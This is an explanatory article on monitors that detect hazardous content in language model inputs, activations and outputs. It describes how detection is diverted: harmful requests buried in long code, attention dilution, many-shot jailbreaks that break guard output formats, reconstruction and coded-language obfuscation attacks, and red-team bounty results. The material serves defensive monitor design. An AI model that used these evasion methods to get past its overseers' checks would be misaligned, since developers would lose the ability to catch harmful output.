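# Monitoring AI outputs and activations for hazardous content independently of attention

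## What these monitors do and how their detection can be diverted

People sometimes ask language models for help with cyberattacks, weapons or other serious harms. Developers train their models to refuse, but this training sometimes fails, so some developers also add a monitor, a detector that scores the model's input, internal computations or output and can stop an answer or alert someone when the score is high. The goal of monitoring independently of attention is to flag a harmful passage just as reliably when the model is also working on another task, or when the passage is surrounded by a lot of harmless text. The phrase is not an established technical term, and no known monitor fully meets the goal.

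A user could ask a model to review hundreds of thousands of words of ordinary code and hide, between two of the files, a request for a program that breaks into a company's database. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built a similar test for Google's Gemini models in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They placed harmful requests about hacking before a long run of openly licensed code, after it, or just before the last repository. One simple detector missed 13.69% of the attacks in short prompts and 99.13% in these long ones. The long prompts used different requests, so length may not explain the whole gap. But the requests in the long prompts were still recognisable, since Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 6.06% of them when prompted to act as the detector.

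### What the model computes

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises every vector. The vectors that leave a layer are its activations, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 vectors at each layer. Each vector comes to hold information about the surrounding text as well as its own token.

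Attention is the step that carries information from one token to another. For the token it is processing, the model computes a score for each token it may draw on. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The current token receives the weighted average of those tokens' information. A layer does this in many parallel units called heads, each with its own scores.

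The models considered here are causal, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In the code base, any file before the harmful request may alter the activations at the request, but files after it cannot. Only the last token can draw on the whole text. A detector that classifies the text from that position depends on attention to carry the evidence there, across any files in between.

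The position of a request also affects how much attention it gets. *FocuSFT* (2026), a paper on training models for long texts, describes two known attention patterns. Models put extra weight on the beginning and end of a text, whatever those parts contain. They also use the first few tokens, the only ones that every later token can draw on, as "attention sinks", which receive weight when nothing else seems relevant. A request in the middle of a code base competes with both for attention.

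### Monitors and their errors

Guard models and probes are two common kinds of monitor in this field. A guard model is a separate language model trained or prompted to label text safe or unsafe. It takes the text and some instructions as input and writes a short verdict, which ordinary software then reads. A probe is a small classifier that takes the monitored model's activations as input. It takes very little extra compute to run because the monitored model has already computed those activations. It outputs a number, and the operator chooses the threshold above which that number counts as a flag.

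Either kind of monitor can fail in two ways, as a table of invented counts shows. In this example, a monitor has examined 10,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless texts | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Unsafe recall is the share of harmful texts that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. At that rate, the monitor still produces more false flags than true ones because harmless texts are much more common. Developers aim for a lower rate in working systems. For example, the detectors for Anthropic's Claude models in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) trigger refusals in 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real users' chats.

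If each of the 100 harmful texts now appears, word for word, inside a long stretch of harmless code and the monitor flags 45, recall has halved. Diversion is this kind of loss, in which other content or another task lowers detection of an unchanged harmful passage.

### Three routes of diversion

Without a separate monitor, an operator has to rely on the reviewing model to do its task and also report anything dangerous it comes across. Shin (2026) tested this kind of arrangement in medicine in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*. Shin wrote 64 radiology cases in text, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding that nobody had asked about. When told to report everything significant, four models reported the dangerous finding in nearly every case. When told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the finding in 8% of cases and Claude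 Haiku 4.5, the best of the four, in 53%. On 24 cases with stronger models, GPT-5 left the finding out of every valid answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro out of nearly every one, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%.

Shin accepts the objection that these models were only following instructions, but replies that a narrow instruction also makes people overlook things in the classic experiments. More usefully for an operator, the models could report the finding, since they did so under the open instruction. The narrow task shortened their answers, which averaged 189 characters for a single question about the nodule and 1,770 for the open request. This suggests assigning the monitoring to a second process with its own instructions. When Shin had another model re-examine each case for omissions, it recovered all the findings that the first model had dropped in 24 cases, but it raised a false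 alert in 12% of comparable cases with nothing to find.

The experiment used small sets of synthetic cases and language models as judges, and the dangerous finding was a medical fact rather than a request for harm. The narrow instruction also didn't tell the models to watch for hazards. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on a model to give an unprompted warning while it does another task, but weaker evidence about a model explicitly told to do the task and watch for hazards.

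A separate detector escapes the competing task, but harmless text can still take weight from the harmful passage inside the detector itself. This is dilution, and it follows from weights that sum to one. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes the weights as a budget of one that more positions must share as the text grows. Take the simplest case, in which *k* harmful tokens all score higher than the other tokens by the same lead Δ, in a text of *n* tokens. The weight on the harmful passage is then

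*k*·e^Δ / (*k*·e^Δ + *n* − *k*)

With 20 harmful tokens and a lead of 5, the passage gets about 75% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, 3% in a text of 100,000 and 0.3% in a text of a million. It would need a lead of about 11.9 to keep 75% at a million tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves more generally that with a fixed lead, the weight on each token shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens, and that the lead needed to hold a constant share grows with the logarithm of *n*.

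Real heads do not give every harmless token the same score, so the formula cannot predict how a particular model will behave, but measurements show the tendency it describes. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful texts in harmless filler and measured how much weight the token that decides the verdict gave to the harmful part in six guard models. As the whole text grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, that weight fell to between a third and a fifth of its starting value. With source code as the filler, the six models' unsafe recall fell from 83.7% to 49.0%. When copies of the harmful text replaced the filler at the same length, the weight on the harmful text rose, so the harmless words caused the drop, rather than length alone. The same spreading of softmax weights also affects retrieval. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) traces failures to find the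 right document in very large collections to it.

A small weight does not by itself prove that the detector has lost the evidence. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) gives a counterexample. A layer can learn to cancel the contribution of irrelevant tokens, so that only the relevant ones affect the average, and a later step can then rescale the result to its original size. A detector that learned to do this would tolerate a good deal of dilution. The falling weights that Chen and colleagues measured therefore count as evidence only together with the falling recall, and they claim only that the two are consistent, not that they have proved strict causation.

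The text being checked can also disrupt the detector's answer. A guard model has to give its verdict in a fixed format, such as the single word "safe" or "unsafe", or software cannot read it. With 32,000-word inputs, four of the fifteen guard models that Chen and colleagues tested gave unreadable answers in 6.5% to 39.7% of cases. The inputs were padded with Wikipedia text, so this failure can happen without an attacker.

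Many-shot jailbreaking can make a guard model's answers unreadable. The attack fills a prompt with sample dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then puts the real request at the end. On 320 such prompts, 88.1% of the answers from the guard model YuFeng-XGuard-8B were unreadable because the sample dialogues had disrupted its output format. Its recall was 10.62%. These percentages imply that about 38 answers were readable and that 34 of them correctly flagged the prompt, so the model may have detected far more attacks than its recall suggests.

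An operator could treat every unreadable answer from a guard model as a flag. That would catch most of these attacks, but it would also block many long, harmless documents, because some guard models often fail on plain Wikipedia text. Probes do not have this weakness because they return a number, not text that must follow a format.

### Two senses of "attention"

The account of dilution uses "attention" to mean a set of mathematical weights, whereas psychologists use it to mean a limited resource. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines it as "the flexible control of limited computational resources", and *Competition explains limited attention and perceptual resources* describes the main problem as not having enough attention. Lindsay adds that the link between attention in biology and the tool in machine learning is not always clear. The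 monitor should be independent of attention in both senses, resisting competing tasks as well as the spreading of weights. Explanations should still keep the two senses separate. A model may omit a finding because its instructions were narrow, without having given the finding too little weight, and Shin's experiments did not measure weights.

The comparison with human perception uses "attention" in its psychological sense. In a 1999 experiment, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris had people count the passes in a basketball video, and about half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade had proposed in 1980 that vision begins with a stage that registers simple features, such as colour and orientation, automatically and in parallel, before attention joins them into objects. A monitor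 that checks everything, whatever the current task, would resemble that early stage. This analogy is not evidence of how AI systems behave, and Shin himself thinks the mechanism in language models is probably different from the human one.

### Why full independence is unlikely

The activations a probe reads are produced by the monitored model's own attention. By the time the model has processed the harmful request in the code base, every layer has mixed in information from the files before it, and the probe reads the result. This limits the probe's independence, even though it looks like the best candidate for an independent monitor because detection is its only task and it does not rely on what the model writes.

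Earlier text can reverse the output of a classifier trained on a model's activations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of Google's Gemma 3 to separate true answers from false ones. It worked when no conversation came before the question. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples, the classifier labeled false answers as true and true answers as false. A classifier for ethical questions flipped in the same way. Adding opposite-day examples to the training data improved the classifier but did not solve the problem. After the researchers replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious, the classifier still flipped on questions about that subject, though it stayed roughly accurate on general science.

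These classifiers tracked truth and ethics, and a probe for hazardous content might be more stable. The classifiers kept their accuracy on unrelated questions, which is some reason to hope so. That reassurance is limited, because an attacker chooses the text before the request and can make it as relevant as they like.

A guard model doesn't use the monitored model's activations, but it has its own attention, where dilution happens instead. A detector with no attention, such as a list of forbidden phrases, would be strictly independent but a poor monitor. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful hacking requests closely resemble the everyday requests of people who defend computer systems, and in some of their test conversations the malicious purpose emerges only over several turns. A monitor has to use context to tell such cases apart, and any mechanism for using context also means that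 irrelevant context can disturb the verdict.

Designers can get partial independence by combining detectors that fail on different texts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a probe and a separate classifier make more independent errors than two separate classifiers do, so the probe can catch some attacks that two separate classifiers would both miss.

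## Choosing where the monitor runs and when it can stop an answer

A developer can prompt the model to monitor itself, attach a probe to it, run a separate text detector alongside it, or check each answer once it is complete. The choice affects what can divert the monitor and how much harmful text a user can read before the answer stops. In the table below, a forward pass is one run of a token through the model's layers, which the model already does to produce the next token.

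| Placement | What it shares with the main task | What can divert it | Added cost | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the monitored model | Everything, including the prompt and the answer | The user's task, a jailbreak or dilution | A few more tokens in the prompt | The whole answer, if the model refuses at the start |
| Probe on the same forward pass | The activations, and therefore the model's attention | Earlier text that changes the activations | Almost none | Everything after the flagged token |
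| Separate text detector in parallel | Only the text | Dilution in its own attention, or coded language | A second model's compute and memory | Everything after the check that raises the flag |
| Check after the answer is complete | Only the text | Dilution in its own attention, or coded language | A second model's compute, and a long wait if the operator holds the answer | The whole answer if the operator held it, otherwise only its later use |

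### Evidence on the four placements

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitize Your Responses*, tested defences that roughly correspond to these placements on requests for private information. In one test, an attacker asked the model to guess personal attributes, such as someone's home city, from their online comments. In another, the attacker asked for details that a different user had typed earlier, such as a credit card number. The researchers also scored the defended models on harmless tasks with worked examples in the prompt. These are the averages over four models:

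| Defence | Attributes guessed correctly | Earlier details recovered | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 28.8% | 43.4 |
| Reminder in the prompt to act responsibly | 44.7% | 11.1% | 33.9 |
| Second model checks the prompt in parallel | 7.5% | 2.1% | 18.4 |
| Second model checks the finished answer | 22.1% | 8.6% | 14.3 |
| Probe during generation, then a rewrite | 3.0% | 1.7% | 42.0 |

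The reminder helped against blunt requests for someone else's details but did almost nothing against the guessing game, where the harmful purpose is less obvious. It asked for responsible behaviour in general, so the result only roughly shows how well telling a model to monitor itself would work. The second models stopped more leaks, but scores on harmless tasks fell by more than half, which suggests that these models also blocked many legitimate requests. The comparison favours the probe, which looks best on every measure. Fu and colleagues trained it on examples from the same datasets they used for the test, while the second models worked from general instructions.

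There is stronger evidence that probes add little delay. Ant Group's Sing Team tested a probe called SingProbe with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024 (*SingProbe Technical Report*, 2026). The probe added 0.18% to the time per token when the server handled one request, and 0.45% when it handled 32 at once. But the operator needs access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a model through another firm's interface usually can't add a probe.

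A separate text detector works with any model whose output the operator can read, but it needs its own weights and stored results for earlier tokens. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) ran a guard model on the same graphics processor as a monitored model of equal size. The guard made each new token take 85.9% longer with 2,000 tokens of context, and used about 2 GiB of extra memory with 8,000. A provider would often reduce the relative overhead by pairing a large model with a much smaller guard, or avoid most of the slowdown by moving the guard to other hardware, which would still cost money.

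A separate detector also checks only the model's output. Red-teamers working on *Constitutional Classifiers++* got models to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which can make a dangerous answer look harmless without the prompt. An exchange classifier checks the prompt and output together, so it has a better chance of detecting such answers.

Waiting for the complete answer gives the detector more context. According to *FreoStream* (2026), streaming detectors block sensitive but harmless text and do worse against jailbreaks because they lack access to later tokens. Streaming also gives a detector more chances to make a mistake. The scoring rule described in *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts the whole answer as unsafe if the detector flags it at any point.

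Training can remove much of this disadvantage. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on complete answers. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it checked them whole, and 36.8% when it checked them repeatedly before they were finished. They also trained a detector of the same size, the Streaming Content Monitor, to score each token as it arrived, using labels for individual tokens as well as for whole answers. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and caught 97.2% of harmful ones. An operator should therefore be wary of running a guard model built for finished text on unfinished answers.

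### Holding text back or releasing it at once

A text detector that monitors an answer as it is being generated usually checks it in batches. The operator can hold each batch until the detector clears it, or release every token immediately and stop the answer if the detector flags it.

Suppose a model generates 50 tokens a second, and the monitor checks batches of 32 tokens and takes 0.2 seconds per check. A batch takes 32/50 = 0.64 seconds to fill. If the operator holds each batch until the check finishes, the user may wait up to 0.64 + 0.2 = 0.84 seconds longer for the text. This delay doesn't build up over a long answer, because the monitor finishes each check before the next batch is full.

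If the operator releases tokens as they are generated, the worst case is harmful text that begins with the first token of a batch. The user sees all 32 tokens before the check starts and another 0.2 × 50 = 10 while it runs, for a total of about 42 tokens, or roughly 30 English words, before the answer stops.

This figure assumes that the monitor can detect the harm from a single token. If it needs *d* harmful tokens, a batch can end after only *d* − 1 of them, which delays the flag by a whole batch. For values of *d* up to the batch size, the worst case becomes 41 + *d* tokens, so a monitor that needs 17 harmful tokens could expose 58.

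Smaller batches reduce both the delay and the exposure. With batches of 10 tokens, holding adds at most 0.4 seconds and releasing exposes at most about 20 tokens. Below that size, a batch fills faster than the monitor can check it, so the operator has to run several checks at the same time or let the checks fall behind.

Frequent checks also take a lot of compute if the detector rereads the whole answer each time. With a check every 32 tokens, it would read 16,896 tokens to monitor a 1,024-token answer. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares a guard model that rereads the answer at each check with a streaming version that processes each token once. The streaming version's processing time grew almost in proportion to the length of the answer, while the other model's grew much faster. Caching can also avoid most of the rereading, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* relies on it to check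 answers in batches.

Checking only the finished answer forces a harder choice between delay and exposure. At 50 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds to write, and the user waits at least that long if the operator holds it for the check. If the operator shows the text as it is generated, the monitor can only trigger the withdrawal of text that the user has already seen and may have copied. *Kelp* (2025), a paper on streaming detection, gives both problems as reasons to monitor during generation.

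The better choice depends on how much harm a short passage can do. The first thirty words of a long set of weapon instructions may be of little use to an attacker. A credit card number is only 16 digits, so a release policy that exposes 42 tokens could reveal all of it before the monitor reacts.

### The Self-Monitor module

The probe in Fu and colleagues' comparison, which they call Self-Monitor, compromises by holding back only the last few tokens. It works as follows:

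1. A hook copies the activations from one layer each time the model generates a token. The layer is about 80% of the way through the model, which is the 26th layer in Llama 3.1 8B.
2. A small neural network extracts features from those activations, and a coarse detector turns them into a probability that the answer is harmful.
3. A fine-grained detector uses the extracted features, along with those of the coarse detector, to estimate which kind of privacy leak is taking place.
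4. A smoothing window averages the coarse detector's probabilities over the last five tokens.
5. If the average exceeds 0.9, the module interrupts the answer.

The window prevents a single high-scoring token from stopping an answer. If one token scores 0.99 and the other four score 0.1 each, the average is 0.28. But averaging delays the interrupt. If the scores jump from 0 to 1 when a leak begins, the average is 0.8 after four harmful tokens and crosses the threshold only at the fifth.

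To make up for this delay, the system holds the ten most recent tokens in a cache, so text reaches the user 0.2 seconds later at 50 tokens a second. When the module interrupts, the system deletes the cached tokens and gives the model a correction prompt, chosen according to the fine-grained detector's result. The model then continues from the text the user has already seen.

Self-Monitor was about 97% accurate across four models and three kinds of leak. It interrupted most of the models within ten tokens on average. It took longer with Llama 2, which Fu and colleagues attribute to that model's tendency to open with pleasantries before it reveals anything. The full system, including the rewriting step, increased generation overhead by 2% and the wait for the first token by 8%.

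These results come entirely from tests of privacy leaks. Besides the two attacks already described, the tests covered attempts to extract private examples from the model's instructions. A request to repeat those instructions is fairly distinctive, unlike many requests for help with hacking. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the same design would detect requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons.

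The training data creates a problem for resistance to diversion, because Fu and colleagues trained the detector on activations from only the first 50 tokens of each answer. The training set therefore contained no examples of harm that begins after a long harmless opening. GPT-4.1 wrote the harmful answers used in training, and an operator might get better results with answers from the monitored model. The researchers also used a single random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Accuracy combines missed leaks with false flags, so it doesn't show whether the module could meet the very low false positive rates that working systems need.

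### How soon streaming monitors catch harm

Some researchers report how far into an answer the monitor flags it. Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor caught about half of the harmful answers within their first 10% of tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. On average, it needed to process 18% of an answer.

An early flag may show only that the detector recognised a harmful prompt. Harmful prompts produced nearly 99% of the harmful answers in Li and colleagues' dataset, and their monitor reads the prompt as well as the answer. The Sing Team makes a related criticism of existing safety datasets, in which most unsafe answers turn harmful near the beginning. A detector can do well on them without showing that it avoids false flags during a long harmless opening.

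The team built a test called SingStreamBench to address this. Some of its answers begin with harmless background and then turn harmful. Others refuse a harmful request, or begin harmlessly and stay harmless. Some prompts place one harmful question among up to three harmless ones, which is a mild form of diversion. The main version has 210 hand-checked examples.

This test measured how well each detector separated harmful tokens from harmless ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means the detector rated every harmful token higher than every harmless one. SingProbe scored 0.960 on Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash model, and the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate streaming guard, scored 0.890.

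Zibakhsh and colleagues instead counted the tokens between the start of the harmful passage and the flag. They replayed 813 harmful answers from Qwen3GuardTest, which marks the first unsafe sentence in each answer, to compare SingProbe and Qwen3Guard-Stream with their own system, ToRA. ToRA runs a slightly modified copy of the monitored model's upper layers alongside the originals. It adds little computation because it reuses the model's lower layers and stored results for earlier tokens, but anything that distorts those layers or results can also affect ToRA.

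The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 5%, and then at most 1%, of a set of harmless answers:

| | SingProbe | Qwen3Guard-Stream | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers caught, 5% limit | 71.8% | 84.7% | 83.6% |
| Median delay, 5% limit | 7 tokens | 7 tokens | 5 tokens |
| Harmful answers caught, 1% limit | 48.5% | 61.0% | 59.5% |
| Median delay, 1% limit | 12 tokens | 17 tokens | 8.3 tokens |
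| Added time per token | 1.6% | 85.9% | 3.5% |

Here the separate guard beats the probe by a wide margin, reversing the result on SingStreamBench. Each did better on the test its own developers created. Zibakhsh and colleagues also point out that the same language model marked where harm begins in SingStreamBench and labelled SingProbe's training data. ToRA has a similar advantage on the other test because it learned where harm begins from Qwen3Guard-Stream.

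The size of the monitored model may also explain part of the difference. Zibakhsh and colleagues used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and a probe can only use what the model has already computed. One of the Sing Team's tests used answers the models wrote themselves and compared SingProbe's verdicts with the majority verdict of three other detectors. SingProbe's average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 0.47 on the smaller Ling model to 0.65 on the larger one. The gap between the probe and the separate guard might therefore be smaller on a large commercial model. ToRA's low overhead is less certain to carry over, since it depends on computing capacity that sits idle when a machine serves one user at a time.

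A monitor that catches more harmful answers does not necessarily catch them sooner. In a single trial run, Zibakhsh and colleagues trained ToRA without labels for where the harm begins. This version caught 85.0% of harmful answers at the 5% limit, slightly more than the final version, but with a median delay of 25 tokens instead of 5.

The kind of text also affects how soon a monitor detects unsafe content. In nearly 86% of cases involving ordinary answers, Qwen3Guard-Stream raised its first flag within the sentence that human annotators had marked as unsafe, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. When the text included the model's reasoning, which is less orderly than a finished answer, the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in only 66.8% of cases.

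An operator can use these delays to decide how much text to hold back. Self-Monitor's ten-token cache would cover the median delay of all three detectors at the 5% limit. At the 1% limit, the medians for SingProbe and Qwen3Guard-Stream are 12 and 17 tokens, so in more than half of the answers they caught, some harmful text would already have left the cache. Holding 20 tokens would cover both medians and delay the text by 0.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. It would not stop the 39% to 52% of harmful answers that the three detectors never flagged at the 1% limit.

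## Building a detector that reads text

How much harm a text detector catches depends on the policy it applies, the examples it learned from and how much of the conversation it reads. Most text detectors are guard models.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Like any other language model, a guard model computes a score for every token that could come next. Before it runs, software fills in a template with the policy, the conversation to check and instructions for the answer. The template for Qwen3Guard-Gen, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, adds a description of the task and a list of harm categories. When Qwen3Guard-Gen checks a response, it also reports whether the response was a refusal.

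Suppose the guard must reply with "safe" or "unsafe", and that each word is a single token. If the two tokens have the scores *z*(safe) and *z*(unsafe), a softmax over just those two gives the probability of "unsafe":

*p*(unsafe) = e^*z*(unsafe) / (e^*z*(unsafe) + e^*z*(safe))

With scores of 3.5 for "safe" and 2 for "unsafe", the probability of "unsafe" is about 18%. The guard would output "safe", but an operator who flags everything above 10% would flag the text. The scores therefore let the operator choose how cautious the monitor should be, which a one-word verdict doesn't allow.

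Comparing the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" also helps when a guard model gives an unreadable answer on a long text, as some do, because software can compare the scores whatever the guard would have written. But the comparison may mean little if the guard was about to write something else. If "safe" and "unsafe" together have only 0.1% of the probability across all tokens, the operator should treat the result as a failed check.

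### Four kinds of guard

| Kind | Example | Output | How the operator changes the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Qwen3Guard-Gen | A label and a harm category | Trains the guard again |
| Prompted general model | Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | Whatever the prompt asks for | Edits the prompt |
| Reasoning guard | gpt-oss-safeguard | Written reasoning, then a label | Edits the policy |
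| Token-level streaming guard | Qwen3Guard-Stream | Probabilities at each token | Trains the guard again |

A developer makes a fine-tuned guard by training a language model on labelled texts. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen team used more than 1.19 million examples, some from people and some from language models. The team paired harmful requests with harmless ones of similar form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard wouldn't learn to flag the word "make". The team labelled unlabelled texts using votes from several Qwen models, which matched human labels with an F1 above 0.9.

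The mix of training examples affects how strict the guard is. When the team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the guard labelled some borderline texts safe that it had previously labelled unsafe. To find texts on which reasonable policies might differ, the team trained strict and lenient versions of the guard on different mixes and labelled texts "controversial" if the versions classified them differently.

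An operator can treat "controversial" as unsafe (the strict setting) or as safe (the lenient setting), and the better choice depends on which definition of harm applies. On the Aegis test set, the 4-billion-parameter guard's F1 was 90.8 with the strict setting and 76.3 with the lenient one. On ToxicChat, which has more permissive labels, it was 69.5 with the strict setting and 82.8 with the lenient one. A low score on a public test may therefore reflect a difference in policy between the guard and the test rather than errors in interpreting the text.

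Prompting a general model takes no training, but it can cost more to run and catch less. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) compared two classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku with prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger and more capable model. The prompts gave Sonnet instructions alone, asked it to reason first, or showed it 32 examples. The fine-tuned pair blocked the most jailbreaks, added the fewest refusals and cost the least. The test covered only chemical weapons, and the researchers had generated training data for that subject, so the advantage may be smaller for a broad policy.

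A reasoning guard is designed to combine special training with a policy that the operator can rewrite. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, in October 2025. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls the approach "bring-your-own-policy". Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a setup in which the policy becomes the system message, which sets the model's instructions. In this setup, the model reasons about the text and ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

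OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested the models with several policies at once, and counted a text as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every policy. The larger guard got 46.3% of texts right, and the smaller one 43.6%. GPT-5 with reasoning, a general model prompted for the task, got 43.2%, and the model that OpenAI fine-tuned to make the larger guard got 32.5%. On ToxicChat, GPT-5 did slightly better than either guard. Fine-tuning clearly improved on the original models, but the guards didn't consistently beat a stronger general model.

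OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform these guards. Because the reasoning takes so much time and compute, OpenAI uses faster classifiers to select content for its internal reasoning guard. Reading the guard's reasoning may help an operator see why it flagged a text, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content or depart from the operator's policy.

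A guard also has to ignore any instructions in the text it checks, since an attacker could have put them there. OpenAI tested a related ability by having a user message try to make the model write "access granted" when the system message had forbidden it. The larger guard resisted in 72.8% of cases and the smaller one in 51.2%, both worse than the models they came from. OpenAI considers this less important because it doesn't intend users to talk to the guards directly, but the guards still read text that users wrote. The test used ordinary chat rather than classification, so it doesn't show how often instructions in the checked text would change a guard's verdict.

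Token-level streaming guards score text token by token instead of writing a verdict. Qwen3Guard-Stream adds two small classifiers to the last layer of a language model, one for the user's prompt and one for the answer. The answer classifier gives each new token a probability of being safe, controversial or unsafe. To avoid reacting to isolated errors, the guard flags an answer only when two tokens in a row count as unsafe or controversial.

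Training this guard requires labels that show where harm begins, which people find hard to agree on. The Qwen team produced them automatically:

1. It cut a harmful answer off after each token and had several language models continue it.
2. Qwen3Guard-Gen judged the completed answers, and the cut-off point became a candidate if at least 85% of them were unsafe or controversial.
3. Another language model judged the text up to that point without guessing what came next, because a harmless opening can also lead to harmful continuations.
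4. The first token that passed both tests marked the start of the harm, and every later token received the same label as the whole answer.

The streaming guard's average F1 was about two points lower than Qwen3Guard-Gen's. The report attributes this gap to the streaming guard's more limited context, but its English results suggest that context explains only part of it. On whole prompts, where both guards see all the text, the streaming guard still scored 1.2 points lower on average across the three model sizes. On answers, it scored 2.5 points lower. At most about half of the gap on answers seems to come from not seeing the rest of the answer, and some of the remainder may come from the different design.

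### Separate classifiers for prompts and answers

A developer must also decide which parts of a conversation each detector reads. Sharma and colleagues used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model without safety training then wrote prompts and answers for each kind. They translated and paraphrased these examples, added jailbreaks, and trained both classifiers on the results.

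The output classifier checked each token as it arrived. Unlike Qwen3Guard-Stream, it learned to predict from the text so far whether the complete answer would be harmful, so it needed only one training label per answer.

The researchers first tested a very strict prototype. They invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most questions in a subject, and offered up to $15,000 for one. The ten target questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, but none reported a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which would have made it unusable.

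On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with only its usual safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

A later version, trained to block chemical weapons content, was much more practical. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts on an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased compute by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure is a rough estimate because it represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations.

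The first test produced no universal jailbreak, but a bug bounty programme for the first-generation classifiers did, according to Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

### Why either half can look harmless

People often need the question to understand the answer. "Use the second one, but double the amount" could refer to a soup or a poison, and nothing in the sentence shows which. A classifier that reads only the answer will usually have to let such sentences through to keep its false positive rate very low.

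The prompt can be just as hard to judge by itself. A harmful request may be indirect, so its purpose becomes clear only when the model starts to respond. The input classifier has already finished its check by then, and the output classifier doesn't have the prompt.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two classes of attack that exploit this separation. Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, scatter them through a larger text, and rely on the monitored model to put them back together. Output obfuscation attacks make the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that it can't be interpreted without seeing the prompt. Sharma and colleagues had trained their input classifier to block prompts that set up coded answers, but further testing revealed ways around it.

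These attacks usually make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions under normal conditions, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined both methods. This loss of accuracy gives some protection against attackers who need accurate technical help. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that reduces accuracy less.

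### The exchange classifier

An exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone, then checks each new batch of the answer along with everything before it. It can therefore connect a disguised answer to the request that explains it, or detect that the model is putting a scattered request back together.

Anthropic's developers found that their ordinary input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges, so they used it to replace both old classifiers and didn't need a new training method.

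They then paid red-teamers to attack the old and new systems with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. They set both systems to the same refusal rate on WildChat, so neither could do better by blocking more conversations.

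| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find such an attack | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Refusals in live traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative compute for the monitors | 100% | 150% |

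The exchange classifier had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per query, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and each discovery was independent, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. A later two-stage system that also used exchange classifiers had five in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate. That makes luck a less likely explanation, although the developers had changed some questions and the bounty rules by then.

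The systems also protected different models. The separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. The developers don't think this mattered much, because earlier results had shown that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

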